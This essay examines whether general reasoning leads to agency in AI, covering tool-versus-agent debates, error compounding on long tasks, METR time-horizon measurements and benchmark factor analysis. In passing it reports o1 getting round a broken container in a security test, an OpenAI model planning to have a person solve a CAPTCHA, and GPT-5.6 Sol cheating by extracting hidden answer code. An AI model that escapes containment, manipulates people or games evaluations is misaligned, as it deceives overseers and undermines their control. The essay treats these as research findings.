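Unlike the four-premise argument, Aschenbrenner's account suggests that the same training could produce both reasoners and agents, whereas OpenAI's scale has reasoners first and agents later. He thinks long, self-correcting thought is most of what a model needs to carry out a long project, and it would also make the model a better reasoner.

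Some of the additions also become easier to make over time. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes language models as a stock of planning ability that future agents can use. It raises the worry that the better the available planners are, the more abruptly capable agents will arrive, though it doesn't consider the models themselves dangerous agents.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, goes further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He compares agents with tools, systems that only answer questions and leave the acting to people, and makes an economic and a technical case for agents.

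The economic argument for letting a system act on its own is that waiting for human approval slows it down. Suppose a system takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves only a tenth of the time. If a better system needs just six seconds, the person accounts for 60 of the 66 seconds, and removing them makes the process eleven times faster. The incentive to let the system act without approval therefore grows as the system gets faster. Branwen also cites chess, where teams of a person and a program beat programs alone until around 2007, when the people increasingly lost games through their own mistakes.

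He argues on technical grounds that agency makes a system more intelligent, because learning involves choices. A system can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, and which experiment to run next. One that makes these choices well will learn more from the same resources than one that passively receives data. He adds what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can always decline to act and just answer the question.

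The proof has the same limitation as the one about pushdown automata. It shows that a suitable agent contains a tool, but the four-premise argument needs to get from the tool to the agent. Branwen also adds the condition that the agent must have had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The most radical version of this argument comes from a commenter on Manheim's post, who suggested that reasoning about unfamiliar problems already requires acting like an agent. Someone trying to prove a theorem might attempt induction, get stuck, suspect that the claim is false, look for a counterexample, fail to find one, notice why she failed, and build the proof around that. The question doesn't come with these steps, so she has to choose each one based on what just happened. If solving hard problems requires this, a system that solves them already has the central skill of an agent, and premise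 2 follows with little further argument.

ReAct builds this idea into its notation by treating thoughts as a kind of action. But counting thoughts as actions makes every reasoning model an agent by definition. Counting answers as actions has the same problem. A more interesting claim is that skill at managing a line of thought carries over to managing a project in the world. It probably does to some extent, since both involve breaking up a goal and abandoning approaches that fail. But a mistake in the world, such as emailing the wrong price to 400 customers, can't be crossed out like a failed attempt at a proof. Results in the world can also take weeks to arrive, and other people react to what the system does.

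### Critics who would keep the reasoner without the agent

The critics mostly accept more of the argument than one might expect. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in 2011 and 2012, in discussions about the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI. One of his criticisms, reprinted in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute seemed to neglect this distinction. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no goal it tries to achieve. It displays a route, which the user can take or ignore.

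*Tools versus agents*, another forum post, quotes his definitions. Both kinds of system first calculate which action would do best by some measure. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. The post gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans: killing everyone and curing all diseases. If the AI is a tool, a person at least has the chance to reject the first plan.

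Karnofsky assumes premise 1 in his definitions, because his tool calculates the best action. The definitions don't address premise 2, but he comes close to granting premises 3 and 4, since his tool and agent differ only in their last instruction. He denies that a tool has to become an agent. He expected tools to be extremely useful and thought they should be our default picture of advanced AI, so he mainly objects to a prediction about what people will build.

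Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to him in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* by redescribing tool AI as a "planning Oracle", a term that emphasises the planning a tool already does. Branwen replied that users want to arrive at their destination and only settle for directions, so competition will favour agents. *Tools want to become agents* adds a more curious argument. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. The tool is one of those resources and may be much more capable than the others, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The tool could recommend this without wanting anything, just by answering the question correctly, although the plan has no effect until someone adopts it.

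Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed another alternative in 2019, which he called "comprehensive AI services". In this model, general ability comes from a large collection of specialised systems, including systems that develop new ones. One service might translate a contract, another check it and a third suggest changes, and each stops when its task is done. Drexler mainly questions premise 2, or at least its assumption that a single reasoner will be able to solve problems in any field. He doesn't deny that services can act, or that somebody could build a general agent out of them.

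The usual reply to Drexler is that somebody has to divide a project into tasks, pass results from one service to the next, and notice when something goes wrong between them. People can do this, but slowly, and a service that did it for them would look a lot like a general agent. Drexler's picture is therefore a good reason to doubt that general ability must come with a single all-purpose agent, but a weaker reason to doubt that such an agent would be easy to assemble.

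In the most developed proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three pillars. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. *Goal-directedness* means preferring some outcomes to others, other things being equal. *Intelligence* covers knowledge, learning and the ability to reason. Each is a matter of degree, and dangerous agency requires all three. They point out that a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have almost no way to act on the world.

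Their "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two. One part, the world model, generates theories that might explain the available data. The other part estimates the probability that a possible answer to a question is true, weighting each theory by how well it is supported. It keeps no memory from one question to the next and has no lasting goals. A user could ask how likely it is that a certain compound slows tumour growth, and would get a probability with an explanation.

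Bengio and colleagues thus deny that intelligence brings agency with it, but they concede almost all of premise 3. They warn that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, even by accident, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, having other software carry out the answers, and feeding in the results. This procedure is the ReAct loop. They also say that someone could make an ordinary language model pursue a goal this way by including the goal in the text at every step.

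Their remedy is a second copy of the system that estimates how likely each question or answer is to cause harm and blocks any that exceed a set threshold. They don't think technical measures will be enough without laws and treaties. These precautions would be unnecessary if the loop were hard to build, so even people working on a reasoner that is not an agent think it is easy enough to turn into one that they need to guard against it.

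### Whether the next step is a question the reasoner can answer

Some skills are hard to state as answers, so Premise 1 is less obvious than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues mention a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water. In daily life, her brain predicts how water will move using fast approximations that she may be unable to put into words. They were writing about how far people can understand a model's predictions, but much practical skill seems equally hard to put into words. For example, a good nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before she can say what she noticed.

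This objection is weaker for a system that works through a computer. Such a system has to produce a good action, but it needn't state the rule behind it. A chess-playing neural network, for example, can instantly propose a strong move without explaining why it is strong. The system's actions are also all short pieces of text or something close to text, such as a command, an email or a click at a certain place on the screen. The objection has more force where an action can't wait for a written answer, as when a car starts to skid. The argument is therefore much better suited to office work than to driving or surgery.

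Premise 2 has a more serious weakness. Human-level reasoning, as used so far, means solving problems when all the needed information is supplied. In the middle of a project, a decision about what to do next rarely comes with all the information it needs, and sometimes the only way to get the rest is to act.

Finding a break in a cable is a simple case of Branwen's point that experiments work better when each one depends on the last. Suppose the cable has 64 sections, one of which is broken, and an engineer can test at any of the 63 joints whether the signal gets that far. If she uses each result to choose the next joint, she can halve the possibilities every time and find the break in six tests. If she has to choose all her tests in advance, she needs all 63 to be certain, because only a test at the joint between two neighbouring sections can show which of those two is broken.

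A pure reasoner could still handle the cable by writing out the whole procedure beforehand: test joint 32, then joint 48 if the signal arrives or joint 16 if it doesn't, and so on. Six tests with two possible results each require 63 instructions. With ten possible results each, they would require 111,111, and when the results are web pages or replies from customers, nobody could list them all. The loop solves this because the reasoner only has to choose the next step for the situation that has actually come up.

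Somebody has to act to get the information, but that doesn't establish that the AI has to. A Scientist AI could suggest the joint, and a person could test it and type in the result. Bengio and colleagues expect scientists to use their system to design experiments in roughly this way.

Supporters can reply that when information is missing, the best answer to "what next?" is to look for it, as in the second step of the ReAct example. This reply works if the reasoner notices the gap. Most exam questions include all the information needed, so a model could excel at exams without being good at noticing gaps. PaLM was often not good at this. Yao and colleagues examined 50 of ReAct's wrong answers on HotpotQA and traced 23 per cent to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had difficulty recovering.

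Some problems also have answers that can't be checked. Whether to phone an angry supplier today or wait until Monday has better and worse answers, as premise 1 requires, but no one can look up the right one, and even the outcome leaves it unclear whether the other choice would have gone better. High scores on problems with checkable answers are therefore only indirect evidence about problems like this.

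### Mistakes inside the loop

Premise 3 is close to true by the definition of an agent, and a system can meet that definition no matter how badly it acts. It doesn't follow that the system will be as good at acting as the reasoner inside it is at answering questions.

One reason is that errors accumulate over many steps. Another is that in a loop, the model's own earlier output makes up a growing part of each question, whereas in an exam a careful person has written every question. Yao and colleagues give an example from the household game, in which the model wrote a false statement among its thoughts and then failed the task. It succeeded when a person deleted that statement and added hints to a later thought.

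ReAct's wrong answers also suggest that PaLM reasoned worse inside the loop than outside it. Reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating the same step, caused 47 per cent of the failures with the loop and 16 per cent without it. Part of that increase arose because invented facts caused 56 per cent of the failures without the loop and none with it, which left a larger share for the remaining causes. But reasoning errors also became more common across all questions. PaLM got 72.6 per cent of questions wrong with the loop and 70.6 per cent without it, so reasoning errors caused wrong answers on an estimated 34 per cent of all questions with the loop (0.726 × 0.47) and 11 per cent without it (0.706 × 0.16).

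Yao and colleagues blame the rigid alternation of thoughts and actions, and they suspect that their simple method of choosing each next word caused some of the repetition. Both problems are fixable and the samples were small, so a model from late 2026 may not have the same trouble. Still, the result is a counterexample to the assumption that a model keeps its full reasoning ability when it alternates reasoning with actions.

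### Memory and learning on the job

Tools are probably the easiest part of premise 4. Granting permissions is technically trivial, though a bank might take years to let a system approve loans. Memory is the most doubtful part.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this the centre of a June 2025 essay on why he didn't expect AGI very soon. He had spent many hours trying to get language models to help with his work, such as rewriting transcripts, and found them decent but no better after months of use. He argued that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. A model starts each session as it started the last one, and its user can only rewrite the instructions.

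His analogy was learning the saxophone. A student normally blows into the instrument, hears the result and adjusts. In his hypothetical, each student gets only one attempt, and after the first mistake the teacher sends them away and writes notes for the next student. No student would play well from the notes alone, however good they were.

If Patel is right, premise 4 fails for jobs that people learn mostly by doing them. His argument doesn't affect premises 1 to 3, and it is compatible with agents that complete a self-contained task in an afternoon.

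Aschenbrenner had proposed a solution a year earlier. He also compared GPT-4 to a clever employee who had arrived five minutes ago, and said that such a person becomes useful after about a month. He thought a very large context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, might be enough to bring it up to date, because the user could give it the company's documents and past conversations. In support he cited Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that learned to use an obscure language from a dictionary and a grammar placed in its context.

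He estimates that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a 40-hour week. Gemini 1.5 Pro's context of a million tokens would hold about four weeks of thought, with no space left for the documents. It would run out at about the time the new employee became useful. Using a larger context or replacing old material with summaries would postpone the problem, but Patel's complaint is that a summary loses most of what practice teaches.

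Another reply is that developers can train the model further on the job itself, which changes the model as practice changes a person. Patel answered that his human editors improved without anyone creating a training programme for each part of their work. A company might well pay for such a programme to teach a task that millions of people perform, like handling insurance claims, but not to teach the habits of one small firm. So whether memory is easy to add probably depends on the job, especially on how much of it somebody can write down.

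### Being able to act and being inclined to

Even if all four premises are true, they are only about what a system can do, not whether it tends to pursue goals that nobody gave it. In the ReAct loop, a person supplies the goal as a line of text. Without that line, the loop has nothing to work towards, although the model is just as capable.

Some writers think that the tendency arrives as well, but for a different reason. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites the security test in which o1 found a way round a broken container, and an OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. These episodes are much stronger evidence that AIs can be resourceful in pursuing an assigned goal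 than that they would pursue goals nobody had assigned.

The claim about training could still be true, and it affects what counts as an easy addition. Bengio and colleagues say that a model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed, but that later training to follow instructions and please users typically gives it goals. If turning a reasoner into an agent takes only a harness, the model's tendencies stay the same, but if it takes the reinforcement learning Aschenbrenner had in mind, developers may change those tendencies while trying to improve the model's abilities.

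### Which of the four readings the argument supports

If its premises hold, the argument supports roughly what it concludes, that general reasoning is sufficient for agency given additions that are easy to make. Because it relies on those additions, it can't support the stronger claim that general reasoning entails agency.

It doesn't support the prerequisite reading either, because it leaves open whether an agent has to be a good reasoner. The commenter's claim about unfamiliar problems goes in the opposite direction, from reasoning to agentic skill, and would need its own evidence. Reasoning and agency will regularly occur together only if developers make the additions, and Branwen's point about slow human approval is a good reason to think that many will.

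The argument's four premises support agency only in the weak sense of OpenAI's one-line definition, which calls an agent a system that can take actions. Bloomberg's longer description is of an agent that can act on a user's behalf for several days. To establish agency in that stronger sense, the argument needs a fifth premise, that a system which usually chooses well at each step will also succeed at the whole task.

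## Why a good reasoner can fail at long tasks

The fifth premise is false in the simplest model of a long task, where a system that chooses well at 99 steps out of 100 fails almost two thirds of 100-step tasks.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, and the system gets each one right with probability *p*, whatever happened at the others. Suppose also that it never repairs a mistake, so a single one ruins the task. Its chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the longest task it can finish with a success rate of *s*, set *p*<sup>*n*</sup> = *s* and take logarithms:

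*n* = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*).

With *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.5, this is −0.693 ÷ −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Accuracy at each step | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 80% success | Chance of finishing 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | almost none |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 13% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 82% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 98% |

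Reconciling a small firm's accounts might take 200 steps. The firm would have no use for a system that finishes 13 per cent of the time, but it might well pay for one that finishes 82 per cent of the time. On an exam with 200 questions, these two systems would average 198 and 199.8 correct answers, and a couple of errors in the answer key would hide the difference. A small gain in reasoning can therefore make agency seem to appear suddenly.

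People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. In a 2023 talk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions and showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive LLMs are language models that write one word after another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that progress can seem to be slowing on tests of short tasks while the length of task a model can finish grows exponentially. The formula supports both conclusions, because errors ruin long tasks and reducing an already low error rate makes much longer tasks possible.

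### Measuring length in human time

Real work doesn't come divided into equal steps. Booking a flight could count as one step, or as forty if each click is a step. METR avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each takes a person. They then had AI agents attempt the tasks, and software scored the results. For each agent, they fitted a curve of this form:

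*S*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>),

where *S* is the success rate on tasks that take a person time *t*, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2, so *h* is the agent's 50 per cent *time horizon*. The 80 per cent horizon comes from the same curve. A four-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, not the agent's.

### The half-life model and its test

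In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) applied the step model to METR's data. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, as a radioactive atom does, equal to its 50 per cent horizon. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task.

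The model predicts that an agent's 50 per cent horizon should be about 3.1 times its 80 per cent horizon (ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.8)). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in METR's original paper, the ratio was 3.9, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), on LessWrong, quotes METR's figures for two OpenAI models, and METR later measured Claude Opus 4.5 on the same original suite.

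| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model's prediction | – | – | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |

All four ratios are above the predicted value, and the last is more than three times that value. The individual figures are noisy, but a simple half-life doesn't seem to describe the newer models. They complete some very long tasks but still fail a fair number of short ones.

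Ord pointed out in a footnote that this pattern could arise because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of the tasks at every length, and 20 minutes on the other half. Its risk of failure is constant within every task, yet its overall 80 per cent horizon is about 14 minutes and its 50 per cent horizon about 87 minutes, a ratio of 6. If the longer half-life applies to six tasks in ten, the ratio rises to more than 16.

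The other obvious explanation is that the risk really falls as a task goes on. An agent might be most likely to go wrong early, when it chooses an approach, and be fairly safe afterwards. Ord adopted this view in February 2026 and gave up the constant half-life. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't establish it. Whenever the ratio of the two horizons is 4 or more, a mixture of tasks with constant but unequal risks can produce exactly the same curve. If the ratio is above 4, tasks whose risk rises or falls as they go on can also produce it.

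Zhao learns more by comparing repeated attempts at the same task. Suppose the risk of failure is constant throughout a one-hour task. Two attempts involve two hours of risk, so the chance that both succeed should equal the chance of finishing a similar two-hour task. If the risk falls over time, the second hour of the long task is safer than the first, so the agent should do better on the long task than on two short ones. If the risk rises, it should do worse.

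In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling risk. The results for all five of the strongest models in the older release pointed towards a rising risk. The newer release gave weaker results, and none of its ten strongest models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes the same mix of difficulties at every task length. An apparent rise could mean only that tasks get harder for an AI faster than they get longer for a person.

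Some data from real work also conflicts with a fixed half-life. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its coding agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour ones. If doubling a task's length squared the success rate, as Ord's model requires, the second figure would be about 21 per cent. Differences in difficulty between tasks are a plausible reason, because the success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

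A high ratio also means that a long 50 per cent horizon is a poor guide to which tasks an agent can do reliably. Even on the half-life model, an agent with a 16-hour half-life would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else made

When a model fails a long task, it may have made a bad plan, lacked some knowledge, or slipped while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues isolated the third cause by supplying the plan and the knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it had nothing to decide. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −30, the totals are 12 and then −18.

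All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, lost the correct total within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant 99 per cent accuracy would have lasted about 69 turns. The researchers also scored each addition separately, whether or not the previous total was correct, and found that accuracy fell as the task went on. The simple formula therefore overestimated how long these models would keep the correct total.

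The researchers tested whether the growing text was confusing the model or the model was copying the pattern of its own mistakes. They replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the invented answers had no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect, so the length of the text alone was not much of a problem for them. Accuracy fell as the researchers added errors, even in larger models.

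Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because the program is trained to predict text, and the most likely continuation of a page full of wrong answers is another wrong answer. They also found the effect in more realistic agent tests, including ALFWorld and WebShop, two of the tests used for ReAct.

Qwen3 reasoning models, which are trained to think before answering, were no less accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers rather than likely ones, or that the models may have worked out each new turn without referring to their previous answers. Deleting old turns from the history also helped models without this training.

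Thinking also let models do far more in one go. The researchers gave them a list of words all at once and found the longest list they could add up with at least 80 per cent success. Without written reasoning, even very large models couldn't get past six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.99 per cent at each step, and Gemini's to about 99.8 per cent. A difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point at each step therefore let GPT-5 handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini's.

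This is decent evidence for a link between levels 2 and 3. The training that turns a chatbot into a reasoner also helped it keep going on a task that needs almost no reasoning. But adding up numbers is very different from running a project. Nothing unexpected happens, there is only one correct next step, and a model could in principle add up a list in parallel instead of one item at a time. Sinha and colleagues consider success at their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

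Work on later models suggests that the formula is often roughly right. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) draws on 10,664 recorded attempts at tasks of varying length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a curve in which success falls by a constant proportion with each added step, as in *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop. In the rest, success typically stayed nearly perfect up to some critical length and then collapsed. The collapses are more worrying for a forecaster, because they can't be predicted from a model's record on tasks just below the critical length. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the choice of model.

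### What repairing mistakes does to the formula

The simple formula assumes that every mistake is fatal, but some can be repaired. A programmer who mistypes a variable name, for example, sees an error message and fixes it. Suppose an agent that makes a mistake at 1 per cent of steps learns to catch and repair nine out of ten of them. Only 0.1 per cent of steps then do lasting damage, and the task length it can complete half the time rises about tenfold, from 69 steps to 693. Its score on an exam that marks only first answers would not improve, because it still makes just as many mistakes on the first try.

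Checking can also do harm. Suppose the same agent wrongly "corrects" one in every hundred correct steps. Its rate of lasting errors becomes 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0109, slightly worse than the original 0.01, and the 50 per cent length falls to about 63 steps. An agent has to be good at recognising both correct and wrong steps to benefit from reviewing its work. In the running-total experiments, telling models to check their own answers didn't fully eliminate self-conditioning.

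Kwa and colleagues saw signs that models were getting better at recovering from mistakes. They read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had failed, and a similar number by a later model, which adapted much better after a mistake. Agents still had trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information.

The type of work matters as much as the agent's skill. When code crashes, the programmer knows something is wrong, but a badly judged email to a supplier may simply get no reply. Ord noticed that people's success rates fall more slowly with task length than a half-life predicts. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20 per cent. People may be better at recovering from errors. However, the data combine people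 of different abilities, which would flatten the curve just as combining tasks of different difficulty would.

### The trend, and where the measurements stop being reliable

Kwa and colleagues found that METR's 50 per cent horizon doubled about every 207 days, and that the 80 per cent horizon grew at almost the same rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's later estimates for several models: 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

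The estimate for Opus 4.6 is much less certain than it looks. METR's 95 per cent interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is more certain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists it at about 4.9 hours on METR's newer suite, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

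For that newer suite, METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and it regards any figure above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so one extra success changes the success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

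Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tried on the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated these attempts. METR doesn't consider either figure a reliable measure of what the model can do.

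When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, its capability testing consisted of five chosen tasks. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

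*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, so I would trust the direction of the trend much more than the figure of a week.

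### Whether the trend shows reasoning turning into agency

Lee's figures don't show a jump in METR's horizons when the first reasoning model arrived, as we might expect if reasoning brought agency with it. The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1 (December 2024), compared with eightfold at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. Growth was faster afterwards, with the horizon doubling about every four months from o1 to GPT-5 and about every three from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6.

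The acceleration fits Altman's remark about level 2 enabling level 3. But over the same period, developers also trained models to use tools and improved their harnesses. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, attributes much of the recent gain to such additions, including programs that run and check code. METR measures the model and harness together, so we can't tell from the trend alone how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

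Marcus also objects that we can learn nothing about reliability from a 50 per cent success rate, and that the tasks cover only software. The first objection is a little too strong, since METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which has grown at a similar rate over the long run. The second is more serious, because the original tasks were all ones that software could score, and they involved no other agents and few limits on resources. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

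OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks suggest a large gap between test tasks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. But OpenAI's agents were also improving quickly. Their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23 per cent in March to twice that in October.

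## Whether reasoning and agentic scores rise together

METR's chart shows how the best models change over time. Another way to look for a link between reasoning and agency is to compare many models and see whether the better reasoners are also the better agents. If they are, that supports the weakest reading of "reasoning implies agency", which is that the two regularly occur together.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests all correlated positively, and he proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, explained this. AI researchers now apply his approach to models and benchmarks instead of people and mental tests.

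### How to extract a general factor

The starting point is a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The simplest method, principal component analysis, goes like this:

1. Put all the tests on one scale. For each test, subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. A model with a score of 1 is then one standard deviation better than average, however hard the test is.
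2. Give each test a weight, and add up each model's weighted scores.
3. Choose the weights that make these totals vary as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise anyone could make the totals vary more by doubling every weight. The result is the *first component*.
4. Divide the variance of the totals by the combined variance of all the tests. This gives the share of the variance that the first component accounts for.
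5. Find a second component in the same way, with the extra condition that it must not correlate with the first.

Suppose there are four tests, and every pair of them has a correlation of 0.73. The best weights are equal, so each is 0.5. The variance of the totals is 0.5² × (4 + 12 × 0.73) = 3.19, where the 4 comes from the tests themselves and the 12 counts each of the six pairs twice. The combined variance of four standardised tests is 4, so the first component accounts for 3.19 ÷ 4, or about 80 per cent. With *K* tests that all correlate at *r*, the share is

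(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) ÷ *K*.

Four unrelated tests would still give 25 per cent, so a share means little without the number of tests.

If all the weights are positive, a model gets a high total by doing well on all the tests, and researchers call the component a general factor. *Factor analysis* is a related method that tries to exclude variation found in only one test, such as luck. If there is only one factor, each test's *loading* is its correlation with that factor.

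Even a table of random numbers has a first component, so researchers need to know how large a component could be by chance. They shuffle the scores within each column, which destroys any real relationship between the tests, and rerun the analysis. They do this thousands of times and keep a component only if it is larger than nearly all those from the shuffled tables.

### The first results for language models

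*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, but three factors described the results better than one. The researchers interpreted these factors, which together explained 82 per cent of the variance, as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Reasoning had a correlation of 0.51 with comprehension but only 0.22 with language modelling, and with so few models the true value of the second correlation could easily be zero.

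Models with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, tended to reason better but predict text worse, so even these basic abilities don't always improve together. Perplexity, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI now prefers, would have been a poor guide to reasoning among these 29 models, although comparing models before instruction tuning might avoid the problem. The researchers acknowledged that the statistical fit was poor, and none of the tasks tested agents.

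According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a single general factor behind 12 tests taken by 591 models. The factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent in people. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

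The early study that bears most directly on agency is by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected scores for 77 models on ordinary tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three for about 97 per cent. They then used the components to predict other scores with a formula of this kind:

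ln(*E* ÷ (1 − *E*)) ≈ β · *S* + α,

where *E* is the model's error rate on the new test, *S* is the list of its component scores, and β and α are numbers fitted to the data. The logarithm makes the error rate follow an S-shaped curve, so it never falls below 0 or rises above 1.

The researchers fitted this formula to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and used it to predict how GPT-4 would do on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They report that the prediction was precise, even though none of the tests behind it required a model to act. Programming ability contributed most, which makes sense for agents that work through a computer, since much of their work is writing commands and code.

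This is probably the best statistical evidence for a link. A forecaster in 2023 with only the exam results could have estimated GPT-4's agent scores well. However, Ruan and colleagues also found that within each family of models, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. More computing power might have improved exam results and agent scores separately, and the prediction would then have worked even if neither depended on the other.

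### Larger tables that include agent tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, ranked models on each of 17 tests (15 elsewhere in its account) and compared the rankings. The median rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so these figures don't isolate the agreement between reasoning and agent tests.

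Because the test scores correlate so strongly, Epoch combines 39 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

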